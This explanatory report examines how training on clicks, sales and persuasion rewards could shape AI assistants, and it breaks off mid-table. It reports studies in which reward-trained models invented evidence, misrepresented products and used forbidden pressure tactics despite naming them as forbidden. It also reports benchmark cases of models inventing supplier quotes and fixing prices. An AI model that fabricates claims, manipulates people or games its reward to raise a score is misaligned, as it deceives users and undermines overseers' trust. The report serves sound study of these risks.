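# How objectives and data tuned for clicks and sales could reach general-purpose AI assistants

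## What is a conversion-optimized objective, and how could one get into an assistant?

A conversion is an action that a business wants people to take and therefore counts, such as a purchase, a sign-up or an app install. For decades, advertisers, search engines and social networks have adjusted their pages, headlines and rankings to increase these counts, or figures that predict them and are easier to measure, such as clicks. A conversion-optimized objective is the goal of increasing one of these numbers, which a person or an algorithm pursues by trying variations and keeping those that score well.

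Developers train general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini differently, first to predict text and then to give answers that people and automatic checks rate highly. Still, when someone asks an assistant which mattress to buy, the answer may draw on a lot of text tuned for clicks and sales, and the company that runs the assistant needs customers too. Whether any of this tuning affects the assistant's answers depends on how developers build and run it.

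### Clicks, conversions and engagement signals

Suppose 1,000 people see a page that links to a mattress shop, 30 click the link, and 3 of them buy a mattress. The click-through rate is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3 percent. Google's help page for advertisers, *Clickthrough rate (CTR)*, gives the same formula: clicks divided by impressions, where an impression is one showing. The three purchases are conversions. Marketers may divide conversions by clicks (10 percent) or by the number of people who saw the page (0.3 percent), so a conversion rate is hard to interpret unless the denominator is given.

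The business decides what counts as a conversion. Google's *Conversion action* describes a customer action that the advertiser has "defined as valuable to your business", and Google's *Conversion tracking* lists newsletter sign-ups, phone calls and downloads alongside purchases. An engagement signal is even broader: any record of behaviour that a company takes as a sign of success, such as a like, a rating, a longer session or a return visit. If fifty of the 1,000 people come back to the page tomorrow and buy nothing, the shop has no new conversions but may well call the page a success.

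### Tuning text and software to a number

An A/B test shows different versions of something to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. The American media site Upworthy chose its headlines this way, and Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the records of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. For each test, staff wrote about five pairings of headline and image for an article, and the site assigned them to visitors at random. Editors saw the clicks on a dashboard and picked a version, not always the top scorer, to use across the site. Across 538 million impressions, readers clicked about 8.2 million times, or roughly 1.5 percent. Other publishers then copied the style. Matias, Munger and colleagues later reported in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* that faulty randomization may have affected 7,004 of the tests.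 This weakens claims about which headlines won those tests, but it doesn't change the account of the procedure.

On a large social platform, a ranking algorithm makes the final choice that people made at Upworthy, and makes it separately for each user. X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, describes how its "For You" feed does this. A model predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, such as liking a post, replying to it, clicking it or lingering on it. The algorithm multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 20 for a reply, a quarrelsome post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. A pleasant post with a 30 percent chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.3, so the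 quarrelsome post ranks higher.

### Where the number parts from what the user wants

Such tuning need not hurt anyone, since people are often glad to have read what they clicked on. But teams that rely on these tests keep every change that raises the number, whatever the reason. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked good beside the poor results. If Bing had judged experiments by those two figures alone, it would have had a reason to degrade its own product. The team instead made sessions per user a key measure, reasoning that satisfied people come back.

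*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* works out two ways in which engagement and benefit can separate. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), a piece of content has a value v, a span q (how long it goes on giving people what they came for) and a "moreishness" p (its power to keep them hooked). W is the worth of whatever else they could be doing. The content that holds people longest is the one with the highest score on

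1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

provided they still choose to use the platform, and the content that serves them best has the highest score on

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Moreishness raises engagement and lowers benefit. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.5, engagement and benefit both equal 2 when p = 0, but at p = 0.5 engagement rises to 3 and benefit falls to 1. A platform can also increase the time users spend by stretching out its content, such as by offering a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have been enough.

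In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between what an engagement-ranked feed shows people and what they want to see, using Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the top ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like these. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Users rated the ranked selection slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) and only its political tweets lower (by 0.18). An engagement objective can evidently serve people tolerably on most topics while failing them on one, in this case politics. The participants were online crowd workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users at large, so the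 exact sizes may not carry over.

The conflict between engagement and user benefit isn't inevitable either. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), which uses another theoretical model, shows that ranking for engagement can leave users much worse off, but that a platform that is patient enough and takes their benefit into account can come close to the best possible result on both. This is difficult in practice because platforms have plenty of data on clicks but little direct evidence of benefit. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which summarizes a workshop with people from seven large platforms, lists the quantity and quality of data among the barriers to using other signals.

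The choice of stand-in measure also matters more as the software improves. Harry Shum, then a Microsoft vice president for Bing, observed in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that when learning systems are powerful enough, this measure strongly influences the results people get.

### How developers build and run an assistant

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete view of how a model is trained. Commercial developers disclose less, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a broadly similar training sequence for ChatGPT.

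In pretraining, the first stage, the model takes in text as fragments called tokens and learns to predict the next one. Each error leads to a small adjustment of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The larger Olmo 3 model went through about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Pretraining and two shorter stages that extend it took about 47 days, and everything after took about 9. Developers choose the material beforehand with quality filters, which are rules or classifiers used to select web pages. The prediction task itself doesn't use sales figures, so the model can learn only from the words on the mattress shop's page.

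Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer first trains it on prompts paired with good answers, which at OpenAI come from people or existing models. The developer then collects judgments about which of two answers is better. In the classic method, these judgments are used to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a new answer. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

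Newer recipes vary this, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines two variants. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed rule that checks the answer. Olmo 3 uses both. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weight of each signal shapes the resulting assistant.

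The developer then has to choose among several candidate versions. The Olmo team repeated each post-training stage with different settings and compared the results. For the stage that trains on example answers, it tried four learning rates in parallel. OpenAI tests a candidate with benchmarks, hands-on trials by staff and safety checks. It then gives the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test and tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

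The released model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it answers, but its answers also depend on its input. Part of that input is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. Another part can come from retrieval, in which software searches the web or a document store and adds what it finds to the input, so the model can use a page published that morning. Separate systems, such as safety filters, product listings and, in ChatGPT, advertisements, can operate around the answer without changing the model's text.

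### Five kinds of path

A channel is any route by which a conversion-optimized objective or text could affect an assistant's weights or answers. Channels work in five ways, and the mattress shop can illustrate all of them.

After two years of A/B tests, the shop's sales page may end up in a pretraining collection, or similar copy may appear among the example answers. The model then learns to imitate the wording, with no information about how many mattresses it sold. Reinforcement learning can instead train the model on sales results. If a developer scored a shopping assistant by completed orders, training would strengthen whatever led to orders, including tactics no copywriter had written down. The developer could use the orders themselves as the score or train a reward model to predict them.

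Selection can favor conversions without changing the training method. A company builds two versions of its assistant and releases the one whose users order more or return more often. One such choice has less effect than the many small adjustments of reinforcement learning, because the company can only pick among versions that already exist. But the effects of repeated choices can add up, and OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT.

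After training, pages that an assistant reads while responding can still influence its answer. A user with back pain asks for advice, retrieval brings in the shop's page, and the page's claims affect the answer. The model's weights do not change, so the next user is unaffected unless retrieval finds the page again.

Business decisions are the remaining path. Suppose the assistant's owner agrees to take a commission on a shop's mattress sales. The deal affects the assistant's answers only if the owner then acts on it, for example by licensing different training data, changing the reward, choosing a different version for release or giving the shop's page priority in retrieval. Staff could also rewrite the system prompt in an evening.

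### Why ratings and return visits belong with conversions

Thumbs-ups and return visits resemble conversions but are not conversions. Someone who presses thumbs-up is judging an answer rather than buying something, so the signal is more like a survey response than a click. Return visits are more closely tied to revenue, since people who come back may subscribe or see advertisements, but people also come back to a tool because it works.

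This report covers both engagement and conversion objectives because they work the same way. Someone counts what users do and adjusts a system to raise the count, which can rise for reasons those users would not endorse. In its account of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI says thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful but can favour agreeable answers. This is evidence about engagement signals, but it does not show that anyone trained an assistant to sell.

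### Four tests for a channel

It is much easier to propose a route from a commercial signal to an assistant than to show that the signal reaches the assistant that way. The minimum to establish is existence, meaning that the signal or text exists in a form that a developer or a retrieval system could use. Establishing connection also requires showing that it reaches the model's weights or answers, since a company may store every purchase its users make and never use the records in training. Outsiders often have only the company's own statements to go on.

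The next step is to show that the signal has an effect, which requires comparing an assistant with the signal to one without it and finding a difference in behaviour. An effect measured in a small open model shows that the mechanism can work, but not how strongly it works in a commercial assistant.

The hardest part is for a habit to survive, because developers keep training the model after any given stage, and filters may remove what got in. When the influence comes from pages the model reads, the equivalent obstacles are the search ranking that determines which pages it gets and the instructions on how far to trust them. Later training does not reliably remove a habit. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed the smaller Olmo 3 model through post-training and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement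 with the user at the expense of accuracy, more than doubled after direct preference optimization (DPO). The increase persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Half of the DPO pairs set an answer from a larger model against one from a much smaller model, and training on those pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. No clicks or sales were involved, but a developer who checked the data only for openly flattering examples could have missed the source.

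## What happens when a language model is trained directly on clicks, sales or persuasion?

Meta has trained a language model on clicks for a commercial product. Since November 2023, Ads Manager, the software businesses use to place ads on Facebook, has included a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser enters ad text, a language model generates variations, and the advertiser picks, edits or ignores them. The tool's first model learned by imitating rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained on records of what Facebook users had clicked.

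### How past clicks became a reward

Even before the tool existed, advertisers often tested several human-written texts for the same ad while keeping the image, title and target audience fixed. This gave Meta pairs of texts that differed only in wording, each with its own click-through rate. In every pair, the researchers marked the text with the higher rate as the preferred one, in the place where a human rater's judgment would normally go. They then trained a reward model on the pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. If two texts have scores r₁ and r₂, the formula puts the probability that the first one wins at

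1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded winners. A one-point lead means a 73 percent chance of winning. The team also tried a model that predicted click-through rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, and this kind of training depends on ranking.

Reinforcement learning came next. The starting point was an imitation model built on Llama 2 Chat, a general chat model with 7 billion weights. For the ads it wrote, training pushed up the quantity

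score − β × (drift from a reference model) − α × (length),

where β and α set the size of the two deductions. The first discourages the model from straying too far from its earlier way of writing. The researchers added the second because the ads were getting too long. They call the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

Jiang and colleagues use clicks as a stand-in for the conversion rate, which they say is usually the true goal but is too noisy to train on because so few showings of an ad lead to a purchase. Rewarding ad text for clicks predates AdLlama. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) traces the idea to work from 2019 that used a model's predicted click-through rate as the reward. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a newer method, whose target is the generated text's click-through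 rate minus that of the human-written original.

### What AdLlama gained

Meta ran a ten-week A/B test on 34,849 advertisers in the United States, beginning on 16 February 2024. It compared AdLlama with an improved imitation model trained without click data. The main outcome was each advertiser's click-through rate on new ads meant to prompt an immediate response, such as a click, a purchase or a sign-up.

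The rate was 6.7 percent higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3 percent instead of 3.1. The reported standard error implies a 95 percent range of about 0.7 to 13 percent for the increase, so it is fairly certain that the rate rose but not by how much. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations of their ads, 19.9 on average against 16.8. Meta's delivery system favors the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may come from giving it more texts to choose from.

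Jiang and colleagues count clicks, impressions, ads and variations. None of these measures would reveal a false claim in an ad, so we can't tell from the trial whether people clicked because the copy was clearer or because it promised more. The advertiser must approve each text before it runs, which could catch an untrue statement about the product, but an advertiser who likes the statement has little reason to remove it.

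### Simulated shoppers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for this kind of falsehood. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions for each item. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different profiles, who each wrote down their thoughts and chose the version they preferred.

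The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred and discards the other. The second, text feedback, does the same and also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked every message against its source for false or misleading content.

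In the table, "gain" is the trained model's head-to-head win rate minus 50 percent, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Training method | Gain | Flagged messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% |
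| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | +2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | +3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | +4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | +4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
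| Social media | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | +5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | +2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The paper's abstract makes these results look neater than they are by pairing figures from different models. It reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama with text feedback. The election figures mix the two models in the same way.

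Most rows show a gain alongside more falsehood, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In a typical case, the trained model described a watch cover as soft silicone when the product description named no material. But the sales figures for Qwen rest on very few messages (0.91 percent of 1,024 is about nine), and the model gained almost nothing from them. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou replaced the personal profiles with bare demographic ones, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 percent on average across models and methods, while the average change in election disinformation was zero. So the trade-off seems real, but it also depends a good deal on who is choosing.

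A simulated audience has other limits. A "sale" here means that a language model preferred one pitch to another for the same product. The model could not choose to buy nothing, and it never received the product, so it could not discover that the cover wasn't silicone. Language models may also favor text that resembles their own. El and Zou therefore showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. This supports the claim that the pitches appeal to humans, but it doesn't show how people react once they can check the facts. El and Zou suggest that real users with outside knowledge might punish fabrication.

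### A prosecutor trained to convince

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built a setting in which false claims are easier to count. They took records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and turned each trial into a game with a fixed list of evidence. One language model plays the prosecutor and sees the list. Another plays the juror and sees only what the prosecutor presents. A fabrication is any specific fact the prosecutor asserts, such as a named witness or a document, that appears in neither the list nor the background to the case.

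A game lasts three turns, and after each one the juror states a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

final probability − starting probability + 0.1 × (format score),

where the format score only encourages the prosecutor to lay out its answer correctly. A "neutral" juror starts at 0.5 and a "stubborn" one at 0.1. The prosecutors were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about 4 and 8 billion weights. Wei and colleagues trained them for 100 steps with a method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at the same case and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average.

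The training greatly improved the models' performance on its own objective. Against the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. That juror's belief in guilt starts at 0.1, so a shift of 0.86 raises it to 0.96, which is close to certainty. Over the same 100 steps, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six.

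In one of these cases, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. To support the charge, the trained 4B model cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a London pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the case dates from before the First World War, when surveillance video did not exist.

Wei and colleagues classed fabrication and ten other strategies as misaligned. Some distort the facts, for example by misrepresenting real evidence. Others put pressure on the juror, for example by dictating what the juror should believe or misstating the burden of proof. The average number of these strategies per game rose by more than 25 percent.

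The habit also carried over to two settings the models had not been trained on. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house with five possible features, such as a garage or a quiet street. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. Both trained models invented substantially more claims in these settings than the untrained ones did, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. The house sale is fairly similar to the mattress shop, but it is telling that a model could pick up the habit in a courtroom and repeat it in a sale.

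### Why the reward treats a lie like an argument

The formula uses the juror's belief but doesn't account for how the prosecutor changed it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the model argues a case four times before the stubborn juror, and that the juror's final belief is 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. Leaving the format score aside, the rewards are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, with an average of 0.55. Only the fourth attempt is above average, so training makes its contents more likely, whether it scored highest because it arranged the real evidence more clearly or because it mentioned a note that nobody had found. The model could therefore learn either to argue better or to cite evidence that nobody has found.

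A juror who caught lies and held them against the prosecutor could still have imposed a truth requirement, but Wei and colleagues' juror was in no position to do so. Its instructions warned that the prosecutor might hold evidence back, but added that "the evidence they do reveal is always true." The result therefore applies to a model that learns to persuade an audience that takes its factual claims on trust. Lying would be less profitable with a buyer who reads independent reviews.

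The 4B model used false information in 73 percent of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one, which was instructed to demand overwhelming and corroborated proof. Because the juror had no way to check the proof, that demand probably just increased the reward for inventing it.

To find which strategies were rewarded, Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt. Misrepresentation, false information and dictating the juror's belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts. So were some legitimate ones, including appeals to logic. These correlations don't prove that any single lie moved the juror, but they suggest that honest persuasion was also rewarded and that training reinforced whatever high-scoring behavior was easiest to find.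 Invention may be easy to find because a case has a limited amount of real evidence and a model can always make up more.

The models did not always recognize their inventions as false, so not all of this was lying. Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims and asked the models whether each was an accurate fact about the case, sometimes as a plain question and sometimes while they were playing the prosecutor. Later versions of a model were worse than earlier ones at rejecting the same false claims, and both did worse in the role than outside it. Training had apparently damaged some of the models' ability to distinguish the case record from invention, as well as their inclination to stick to the record.

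### Which safeguards helped

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model what it may not do. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor definitions of all 31 permitted and 11 forbidden strategies. This cut the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2 percent for the 4B model and 13.8 percent for the 8B model, before any reinforcement learning. Training the models first on 614 transcripts in which the speaker used no forbidden strategy reduced the number further. With transcripts from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, the 4B model's count fell by 45.1 percent.

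Training on the belief shift undid most of this within 100 steps. In some transcripts, the model wrote in its reasoning which strategies were forbidden, then used them in the speech that followed. This should discourage developers who hope to protect an assistant with a good system prompt or a clean early stage of training. The models that had started from GPT-5.4-mini's transcripts still behaved somewhat better than the others.

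Changing the reward helped more. In another experiment, a judge model read each game, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 points for every misaligned strategy it had used. The penalty for three strategies was therefore 0.9 points, equal to the largest shift the stubborn juror could make. After 200 steps with the penalty and the written guidance, the number of misaligned strategies fell by 56.7 percent for the 4B model and 55.3 percent for the 8B model. When training also started from GPT-5.4-mini's clean transcripts, the reductions were 72.1 and 60.5 percent.

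Combining guidance, clean transcripts and the penalty led to smaller gains in persuasion. The belief shift grew by 31.0 percent for the 4B model and 48.5 percent for the 8B model. Under the plain reward and the basic prompt, it had grown by about three quarters for the 4B model and more than doubled for the 8B model. A company that measures success by conversions would see that difference in its figures, but might never see the fabrications.

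The penalty was also better at removing pressure tactics than at removing distortions of fact, which is a concern for sales uses. Its effectiveness depends on the judge's accuracy. The same model set the penalties and counted the strategies afterwards, so the prosecutor could in principle have learned to avoid detection rather than to stop using the strategies. Human reviewers checked 30 games, including some from penalty-trained models, and agreed with 95 percent of the judge's verdicts, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

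The models learned to spot fabrications almost perfectly, but training still rewarded them for making false claims, and they used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

### Do developers train general assistants this way?

Meta has already used its click data as a reward to train a language model, AdLlama. But AdLlama writes advertisements inside a tool for advertisers, and a company can keep a model trained on clicks separate from its general-purpose assistant. Jiang and colleagues propose extending their method to email campaigns, product descriptions and customer support agents, with resolution rates or satisfaction scores as the measure. Using it for support agents would bring the method closer to a general-purpose assistant, because support agents hold conversations.

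Wei and colleagues go further and state that frontier models are now trained on tasks such as running a company and negotiating. They cite no source, and their experiments with small Qwen models can't confirm the claim. It is plausible, because software can easily check how much money is left in an account at the end of a business simulation, which makes the balance a convenient reward, and because developers have an obvious interest in agents that can bargain with suppliers. But of the four tests, plausibility can help with existence at most. The reward signals that OpenAI has described don't settle the matter either, because OpenAI didn't give a full list of training tasks.

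Some people try to answer this question by studying how models behave when they run a business. The best-known test is Vending-Bench 2, from the evaluation company Andon Labs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, handling stock, prices, fees and negotiations with suppliers. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

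Claude Opus 5, released by Anthropic in July 2026, set a vending test record with an average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model made up supplier bids in the process. TechRepublic says the record came from a competitive run, while the Japanese site TechFeed says it came from the solo test, which fits the five-run average better. TechFeed puts Opus 5 at about $7,000 in the competitive version, called Arena, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol. It adds that Anthropic had presented Opus 5 days earlier as having the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models.

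Claude Fable 5 had behaved no better about a month earlier. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that it told a supplier about a lower quote that did not exist, and that in five Arena runs it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In other simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. The company comments that models become inclined to behave badly if their training environment rewards it. That may be right as a general explanation, but the vending test provides no information about Fable 5's training environment.

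Such conduct has at least two other explanations, the prompt and the pretraining data. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reports that the test told an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a similar but milder goal when it let the model run a real shop in its office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) quotes the instructions, which were to generate profits. A model can follow an instruction to make money without ever having been rewarded for a sale, and its pretraining data will have included plenty about hard bargaining.

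The other explanation is that the model has identified the setting as a simulation. At one point, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway." How a model behaves in what it treats as a simulation may be weak evidence of how it would treat real customers, and even weaker evidence of what its developer rewarded.

The results also suggest that training for profit isn't the whole cause, because worse behavior didn't always go with better results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, as one would expect if training for profit were the whole cause. But Fable 5 then behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and still lost to it in Arena. Fable 5 also finished behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to fix prices.

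Two kinds of evidence would be far more informative. A developer could publish the tasks and rewards it uses in reinforcement learning, or someone with access to a model's intermediate versions could compare those from just before and after a stage of commercial training. Wei and colleagues made essentially this comparison with their prosecutor.

### Whether learned deception spreads

If a developer rewards an agent for closing deals, ordinary users will mainly want to know whether the effects spread to other tasks. The Old Bailey models also fabricated in house sales and nutrition advice, but in both cases the model was still trying to persuade someone. Those results don't show whether a model would fabricate when someone asks about back pain and persuasion isn't part of the task.

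Wei and colleagues came closest to this situation when they simply asked the models whether a claim was true. This test involved no juror and no reward for persuasion, yet the trained models accepted more false claims than they had before training. The claims came from the same kind of trial the models had trained on, so the effect spread to a different task within a familiar subject.

Wei and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues' *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2026) as evidence that learned deception can sometimes spread to areas unrelated to the original training. The paper's title points to misaligned training samples and biased interactions with users as the causes, neither of which is the same as a reward for sales. El and Zou cite a similar, earlier finding by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on narrow sets of unsafe examples and then saw harmful or deceptive behavior outside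 the area those examples covered.

Whether a sales reward would do the same probably depends on how strongly the developer holds the model to its earlier behavior. AdLlama's training penalized drifting from a reference model. Wei and colleagues used a small penalty of the same kind, but it did not stop the fabrications. El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues in which such penalties reduced the spread of bad behavior after narrow training but also lowered performance somewhat.

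## How much text written for clicks ends up in pretraining data?

Even a developer that never rewards its model for a sale trains it on plenty of text written to sell things. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text by type of page. Product pages, listicles (articles in list form, such as "top 10" pieces) and advertising or spam made up about 17 percent of the text, and about 7 percent after either of two well-known quality filters was applied. These figures give only a rough idea of the scale, because they depend on which page types one counts and don't come from a commercial assistant's training data.

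### Pages built to attract clicks

Text written for clicks or sales takes several forms. Shops write product pages, as well as landing pages for people who arrive from an ad, and may test both for years. Publishers write search-optimized articles, choosing headings, keywords and length so that search engines rank the page highly. Affiliate reviews recommend products and link to a seller, who pays the reviewer a commission on the resulting clicks or purchases. News and entertainment sites use clickbait headlines like those Upworthy tested. Social posts ranked by likes fit the category less well because nobody may have tuned the words, but frequent posters learn what gets likes.

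These differ in how much of their text was tuned. A tested headline might be 15 words above an 800-word article that wasn't tuned, so it makes up less than 2 percent of the page. On a mattress shop's sales page, every sentence may have been tuned. A web crawl doesn't record which wording won a test, so researchers have to count something visible instead, such as the page's format or its affiliate links.

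For *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) counted affiliate links in the pages that search engines return. They ran 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" on three search engines, repeated them for about a year up to September 2023, and saved the top 20 results each time. Affiliate links appeared on 29 percent of the pages returned by Startpage, which passes on Google's results, 42 percent of those from Bing and 41 percent from DuckDuckGo. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording.

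In ClueWeb22, a large crawl of popular web pages, only 2.35 percent of pages contained affiliate links. That figure is probably a little low, because Bevendorff and colleagues looked only for links belonging to the nine largest affiliate networks. Shopping searches return a higher concentration of affiliate pages than a general crawl, which also includes recipes, sermons and football reports. Judging training data by the results of product searches therefore overestimates the problem. An assistant that searches the web while answering shopping questions does encounter the higher concentration, but that is a separate channel from pretraining.

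A broader definition gives a much higher figure. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate by Lewandowski and colleagues that at least 80 percent of web pages use search engine optimization in some form. But that estimate draws on 41 measures, including the use of an optimization plugin and how fast the page loads, so it can include harmless pages, such as a fast-loading page about medieval bridges. The useful figure lies between 2 and 80 percent, and sorting pages by format is the best available way to narrow that range.

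### From crawl to training set

Open projects document how they turn a crawl into training data, and their steps are generally similar. They start with text from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly publishes snapshots of web pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a collection of 15 trillion tokens drawn from 96 of these snapshots. Wettig and colleagues used a smaller pool from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a public benchmark for comparing ways of selecting training data, and report how much text remained at several stages of processing.

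First, text extraction software strips out the page's code and tries to drop menus and other clutter, which left Wettig and colleagues with 1.64 trillion tokens. This step removes some commercial tuning by accident. If the mattress shop found that a green button sold more than a red one, extraction removes the button and its color, but it keeps wording the shop chose based on what it learned.

Blocklists then remove pages by web address or because they contain banned words. They work best against sites that stay at the same address, but Bevendorff and colleagues found that spam review sites were usually short-lived and that some used domains that had quite likely been sold or hijacked. A list from last year could easily miss a spam site that has since taken over the address of a respectable parenting blog.

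The next step applies simple rules to the text itself, such as limits on page length, average word length and repetition. These catch broken or garbled pages, but a professionally written sales page passes them easily. They also throw out good material. Earlier work by Su and colleagues found that standard rules removed 18 percent of high-quality tokens, according to *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026).

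If 500 shops paste in the same manufacturer's description of a mattress, deduplication should remove most of the copies. Five hundred affiliate reviews of that mattress are more likely to survive, because each is worded slightly differently. Together, the rules and deduplication reduced Wettig and colleagues' pool from 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion, about an eighth of its original size.

The last step is a quality classifier, which scores every page so that the developer can keep the highest-scoring ones. Wettig and colleagues compared two such classifiers. FineWeb-Edu's is a small model that imitates a large model's ratings of how educational a page is. The FineWeb team used it to select a 1.3-trillion-token educational subset of its collection. The DataComp-LM (DCLM) classifier uses fastText, a simple program that works from a page's words and short phrases, to estimate how closely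 the page resembles a set of reference texts.

The simpler kind of classifier is cheaper to run. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens takes about 6,000 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors with a classifier based on a language model, and about 1,000 hours on one machine with 80 ordinary processors with fastText. But fastText looks at words and short phrases, so it can't tell whether the mattress helps with back pain. No step in this sequence directly tests whether a page is trying to sell something, so sales copy is removed only if it also looks broken, duplicated, uneducational or unlike the reference texts.

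### What the filters leave behind

To find out what was in their 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues defined 24 formats for web pages and had a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, label a sample of pages. They then trained a much smaller model to predict those labels and ran it on the whole collection. The small model's labels matched the large model's about 92 percent of the time on pages that the large model had labeled with high confidence.

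For each of the two quality classifiers, they kept the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens, or 15 percent, and looked at the mix again. The table shows the percentage of the text in some of the formats.

| Format | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
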